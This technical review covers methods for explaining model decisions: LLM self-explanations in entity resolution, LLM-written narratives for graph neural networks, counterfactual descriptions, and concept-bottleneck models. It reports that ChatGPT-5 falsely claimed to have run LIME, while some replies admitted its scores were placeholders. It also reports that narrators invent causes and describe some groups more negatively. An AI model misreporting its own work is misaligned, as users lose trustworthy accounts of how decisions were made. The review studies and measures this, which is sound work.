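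The most direct comparison comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 refer to the same camera. It resembles link prediction, since a match amounts to a "same as" edge between two records. But the records in this study had no neighbours, so the results don't show how models explain their use of a graph's structure.

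In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the open model Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Seven are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers created the other three: fictional books, fictional car parts, and a stress test with 105 text fields per record.

They used a single prompt to ask for an answer, an influence score for each feature, and a counterfactual that would flip the answer. A feature was either a whole field, such as the title, or a single word. They tried three prompting strategies: plain instructions, an instruction to reason step by step, and ten solved examples with explanations.

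They compared the replies with three post-hoc methods made for this task. LEMON fits a LIME-style formula to the model's answers. CERTA finds a third record that would reverse the answer and copies its fields into one of the original records until the answer flips. It repeats this with many third records and counts how often each field was involved. MINUN looks for a short series of edits that flips the answer, where each edit makes one record more like the other.

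To measure faithfulness, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10% of features, then larger shares up to 90%, and recorded the F1 score of the model's answers each time. The measure is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area is better because it means performance dropped sharply soon after the features scored as most important were removed. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that flipped the model's answer when the researchers ran them.

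| | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Validity, whole fields (higher is better) | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |
| Validity, single words (higher is better) | Generally lower than post-hoc | 0.67–1 |

For whole fields, 19% to 37% of the changes the models proposed failed to flip their own answers. The gap in validity between the two approaches varied widely. With solved examples, Claude scored only 0.06 below MINUN for whole fields, while Llama with plain instructions scored 0.38 below CERTA for single words.

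Both measures favour the post-hoc methods by design. CERTA reports a counterfactual only after the answer has flipped, so its perfect validity on every dataset is expected. The faithfulness test deletes features, and post-hoc scores come from similar changes. Testing such changes is an advantage for a user who wants to know what would change the answer. The faithfulness measure is also flawed because F1 compares the answers with the correct labels. If deleting a feature turns a wrong answer into a right one, the change counts against the explanation, even though the feature clearly mattered.

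The self-explanations also varied with the prompt. For Claude and Llama, feature rankings from two different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 the average correlation was about 0.6. Explanations within a single reply were inconsistent as well. On average, at most 5% of the words a model changed in its counterfactual were among those it had scored as most influential.

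Claude's scores were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, although solved examples removed most of this difference. This is a problem because users most need explanations for wrong answers, which they are most likely to dispute. The post-hoc explanations were almost equally good whether the answer was right or wrong.

The researchers also asked each model how it had calculated its scores, and collected 20 replies per model. ChatGPT-5's replies usually claimed that it had run LIME and gave the formula, but several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a simple comparison of fields and stated that it had not run LIME. Llama's replies named a different method from one record to the next. A model's account of how it produced an explanation therefore needs checking as much as the explanation does.

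### Using the model's reasons to choose the tests

Ellmer, the method that Teofili and colleagues propose, treats self-explanations as guesses about where to look. It works in four steps:

1. The model explains its answer under all three prompting strategies.
2. The software takes the highest-scoring features from each explanation and keeps those that appear most often. The shortlist initially holds half of the fields, or five words.
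3. If the shortlisted features' scores add up to less than 0.5, the software lengthens the list.
4. A post-hoc method, such as CERTA, runs as usual but changes only the shortlisted features.

The results were almost as good as those of the full methods. Ellmer combined with CERTA differed from CERTA alone by an average of 0.01 in faithfulness and had identical validity. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of ten, while its results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. For a prompt with 20 parts, a shortlist of five would cut the number of subsets from about a million to 32, which would take 640 calls at 20 calls per subset.

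Ellmer can miss an influence that the model's explanations never mention. When GPT-3.5 chose between candidates for a nursing job, its explanations never mentioned gender, so a shortlist based on them would have left gender untested. The threshold in the third step doesn't prevent this, because the model supplies those scores too. A simple check is to delete everything outside the shortlist at once. If the answer changes, something important is missing from the list. The developer should also test any feature that matters to users or under the law, even if the model doesn't mention it.

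### Turning scores into text

Most users find a list of scores hard to read, so researchers have used language models to write explanations from the scores or counterfactuals that GNN explainers produce.

*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) combines measured influence with generated text using a single prompt. GNNExplainer first scores the features and edges behind a graph neural network's (GNN's) prediction. GPT-4o then receives these scores, the node's data, its neighbours' labels and the prediction, and writes a short narrative. One of the paper's two datasets links 400 basketball players through Twitter, and the GNN predicts whether a player earns more than the median salary.

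Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Understandability averaged 3.3 for GNNExplainer's output alone and 4.3 for the narrative, and 19 of the 20 called narratives a useful addition. These ratings measure plausibility. Cedro and Martens did not test whether the narratives matched GNNExplainer's scores, and they leave quantitative evaluation to future work.

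*GraphNarrator* trains the writer instead. Pan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GraphNarrator*, start with a score for each word and node in a text-attributed graph. They put the scores in brackets after the words, and GPT-4o mini writes candidate explanations from the result. Three measures decide which candidates to keep. In simplified form, they are

$$f_S = \log\frac{P(R \mid G_M, E)}{P(R \mid G_M)}, \qquad f_F = \log\frac{P(\hat{y} \mid E)}{P(\hat{y})}, \qquad f_B = \frac{|E|}{|G|}$$

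Here *E* is the explanation, *R* the most influential words, *G<sub>M</sub>* the graph's text with those words hidden, and *ŷ* the GNN's prediction. The first measure is high if the explanation helps a small open model guess the hidden words. For example, if the probability of those words rises from 0.02 to 0.08, *f<sub>S</sub>* is log 4, or about 1.39. The second is high if the explanation makes the prediction easy to guess, and the third is the explanation's length relative to the graph's text. Pan and colleagues fine-tune the model that writes the explanations on candidates that rank in the top half on all three measures, and repeat the process. They then train Llama 3.1 8B on the best texts to write explanations from the graph and the prediction, without any scores.

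The results suggest that the measured influence contributed less than the design implies. On Cora, *GraphNarrator* scored 0.418 on a version of the first measure that covers the top 10% of words, while GPT-4o, which was given only the graph and the prediction, scored 0.414. When Pan and colleagues removed the influence scores from *GraphNarrator*'s training input, it still scored 0.402. Its advantage over GPT-4o was larger on a dataset of history books (0.533 against 0.456). Influential words are often the obvious topic words, so a model can mention them without any information about what the GNN used. The second measure is also easier to satisfy than a test on changed inputs, since a text can do well just by making the category obvious.

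A counterfactual gives the language model something more definite to describe. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024) use two explainers that look for a small change that flips a GNN's prediction. One deletes edges and the other changes the words attached to nodes. An open Qwen2.5 model then receives the original and changed graphs and describes the difference.

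The researchers also had the model fill in a fixed dictionary with the target node, its new category, and its features and neighbours before and after the change, so that software could compare its answers with the graphs. On Cora with deleted edges, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, identified the target node in 62% of cases and the remaining neighbours in 50%, while the smallest got nothing right. These are small models from 2024, and current API-only models would very likely make far fewer such errors.

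### Reasons that the scores do not support

A language model can copy every number correctly into its explanation and still invent a cause. *GraphXAIN* encourages this by prompting GPT-4o to suggest why each feature pushed the prediction in a certain direction and to draw on outside knowledge. GNNExplainer's scores measure how much a feature mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted salary, so GPT-4o had to guess the direction.

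GPT-4o's guesses about small forwards conflict. For one player whom the GNN placed in the high-salary group, it wrote that small forwards often command higher salaries. For another, in the low-salary group, it wrote that the position is less often associated with a high salary, but a second narrative about the same player, based on a larger subgraph, described the position as common among well-paid players. These general statements cannot all be true, even though a feature can push a GNN's predictions in different directions for different players. The narrative for the first player also left out his highest-scoring feature, a different playing position.

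Counterfactual descriptions have the same problem. Cedro and Martens reprint three that Giorgi and colleagues' method produced for Cora. In one, a Theory paper lost its link to a Case-Based paper but kept its link to another Theory paper, and the GNN then reclassified it as Case-Based. The description attributes this partly to weaker influence from Theory papers, although the paper had lost no link to one. Another description attributes a paper's new category mainly to its neighbours' new categories. The GNN in that study classifies papers from their words and links, not from their neighbours' categories, so the same edit probably caused both changes. The dictionary check would catch neither error, because it covers the facts about the two graphs but not the reasons that connect those facts.

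A narrator can also introduce bias. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion and education, based on tabular data rather than graphs. A separate model made each decision, and SHAP scored its inputs. The researchers told the narrator the person's true group (by sex, age or race, for example), withheld it or swapped it for another. When told the group, the narrators gave less explanation to some groups that have faced discrimination or negative stereotypes, or described them more negatively. The deciding model never had this information, so the difference came from the narrator.

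The narrators also made plausible but false statements about the scores, and certain feature values made these errors more likely. Some groups had those values more often and so received less faithful explanations. A more faithful narrator removed these differences, and withholding the protected information removed most of the others, but neither step was enough alone. A lender that uses an API-only model as a narrator should therefore avoid sending it personal data that the deciding model did not use, and should still check what it writes.

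### Checking each claim

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates part of this check, again for tabular data. One language model writes a narrative from SHAP scores. A second model extracts each feature's rank, its value, and whether it pushed the prediction up or down, as stated in the narrative. A simple program compares these with the originals and reports any mismatch using a sentence template that names the feature and the type of error. The first model then revises the narrative.

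In one example about a student, the narrator gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, swapped that feature's rank with another's and reversed the direction of a third feature's influence. The check caught all of these errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of feedback reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. A narrative counts as unfaithful if it is inconsistent with the SHAP scores, but those scores may describe the deciding model poorly. The extraction step also relies on a language model, which can misread the narrative.

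Invented reasons can still pass. Take the library's new paper that cites two Computer Vision papers. Removing both citations lowered the share of "Computer Vision" answers from 85% to 30%, and removing the paper's own text lowered it to 65%. An invented narrative might read:

> (a) The model chose Computer Vision mainly because of the two cited papers. (b) The paper's own text mattered less. (c) Authors tend to cite work in their own field, so the model treated the citations as strong evidence.

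The measurements support claims (a) and (b). Claim (c) contains no wrong rank, direction or value, so the program would accept it, but no test showed why the citations mattered. The developer should require a measurement for every causal claim and delete any claim without one. A fixed template is safer still: "Without the two cited papers, the model chose Computer Vision in 30% of runs instead of 85%." The template reads less smoothly, but software can fill in the numbers without a narrator.

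### What works through an API

In these methods, an API-only model can either make the decision that needs explaining or write the explanation of another model's decision.

| Method | Can an API-only model make the decision? | Can an API-only model write the text? |
|---|---|---|
| *GraphXAIN* | Yes, if deletion tests replace GNNExplainer | Yes |
| *GraphNarrator* | Yes, if scores from repeated queries replace those from inside the GNN | Yes, but training it requires a fine-tuning service |
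| Counterfactual descriptions | Yes, if the software finds the change by repeated queries | Yes |
| GSPELL | No | No |

A developer can use *GraphNarrator*'s selection step without fine-tuning by sampling several explanations and keeping the one with the best scores. To find a counterfactual, software can remove parts of the input until the result changes, as it does with items in recommendation histories.

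GSPELL, the method in *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), needs access to the internals of both the GNN and an open language model. It trains a converter that maps the list of numbers the GNN computes for each node to a few artificial tokens. It inserts these tokens directly into the language model's internal input, and the language model then judges whether each neighbour supports the GNN's prediction. An ordinary API accepts neither the GNN's numbers nor the artificial tokens.

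One argument is that a language model cannot explain a GNN from its inputs and predictions alone, because another model could make the same predictions for different reasons. This objection is sound when the language model is asked to guess the reasons. It is weaker against deletion tests, since two models that agree on the original input will often disagree once a neighbour is removed.

Access to the internals also brought no consistent gain. Baghershahi and colleagues measured how often the GNN made the same prediction when given only the neighbours that an explanation selected. On an Amazon dataset, it did so 91.1% of the time with GSPELL and 86.0% with a baseline that used only a language model. On Cora, the rate was 86.5% with GSPELL and 94.5% with the baseline, although GSPELL selected fewer nodes (2.1 on average, against 3.3). Baghershahi and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations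 may not reflect the true causes of a prediction.

### Predicting from named concepts

A developer can avoid explaining an API-only model's decisions by using the model only to help build a smaller one. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Graph Concept Bottleneck (GCB), which classifies a node from about 30 named concepts, such as "Bayesian Networks".

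Language models help with the preparation. GPT-3.5 lists concepts for sample nodes from several datasets, and the researchers train a GNN so that its numbers for a node resemble a text encoder's numbers for the matching concepts. For the new task, a language model proposes concepts for each category, and software removes those that are too long, redundant or too close to a category's name. The activation of concept *c<sub>j</sub>* for node *x* is the similarity

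$$a_j = \cos\bigl(f(x),\ t(c_j)\bigr)$$

where *f* is the GNN and *t* the text encoder. A further training step gives each concept a weight and penalises the sum of the weights, which pushes those of unhelpful concepts towards zero. The software keeps the 30 concepts with the largest weights, and a small network learns to predict the category from their activations alone.

Once the system is running, no language model takes part in the decision. The developer holds all the weights, so a provider's update cannot change the answer, and the developer can lower one activation and see at once whether the category changes. GCB lost little accuracy on Han and colleagues' standard tests. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the categories, for GCB and the best of the nine other models they tested.

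| | Cora | CiteSeer | Instagram | Reddit | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 70.5 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| Best other model | 74.6 | 65.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 73.0 |

GCB often did better than the other models when some categories were more common in training than in testing. On Reddit, with common categories twice as likely to enter the training data, it scored 43.7, while none of the ordinary neural networks exceeded 17.1. The comparison included no API-only language models, so a developer who wants to replace one has to measure the loss in accuracy on their own data.

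The names of the concepts can also mislead. Han and colleagues replaced them with meaningless names, such as "1" and "99", and retrained the final network. Performance on the standard tests fell sharply when there were few concepts, but came close to performance with the real names when there were many. The network could evidently use patterns in the activations that had nothing to do with the names. Han and colleagues recommend 30 to 50 concepts, partly for this reason.

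The explanation also doesn't cover how the GNN computed the concept activations. If P1 has a high activation for "Medical Imaging", its author may ask whether that came from the abstract or the citations, and the activation alone doesn't show which. But the developer can investigate this with gradients, or by deleting citations as often as necessary, without paying for API calls.
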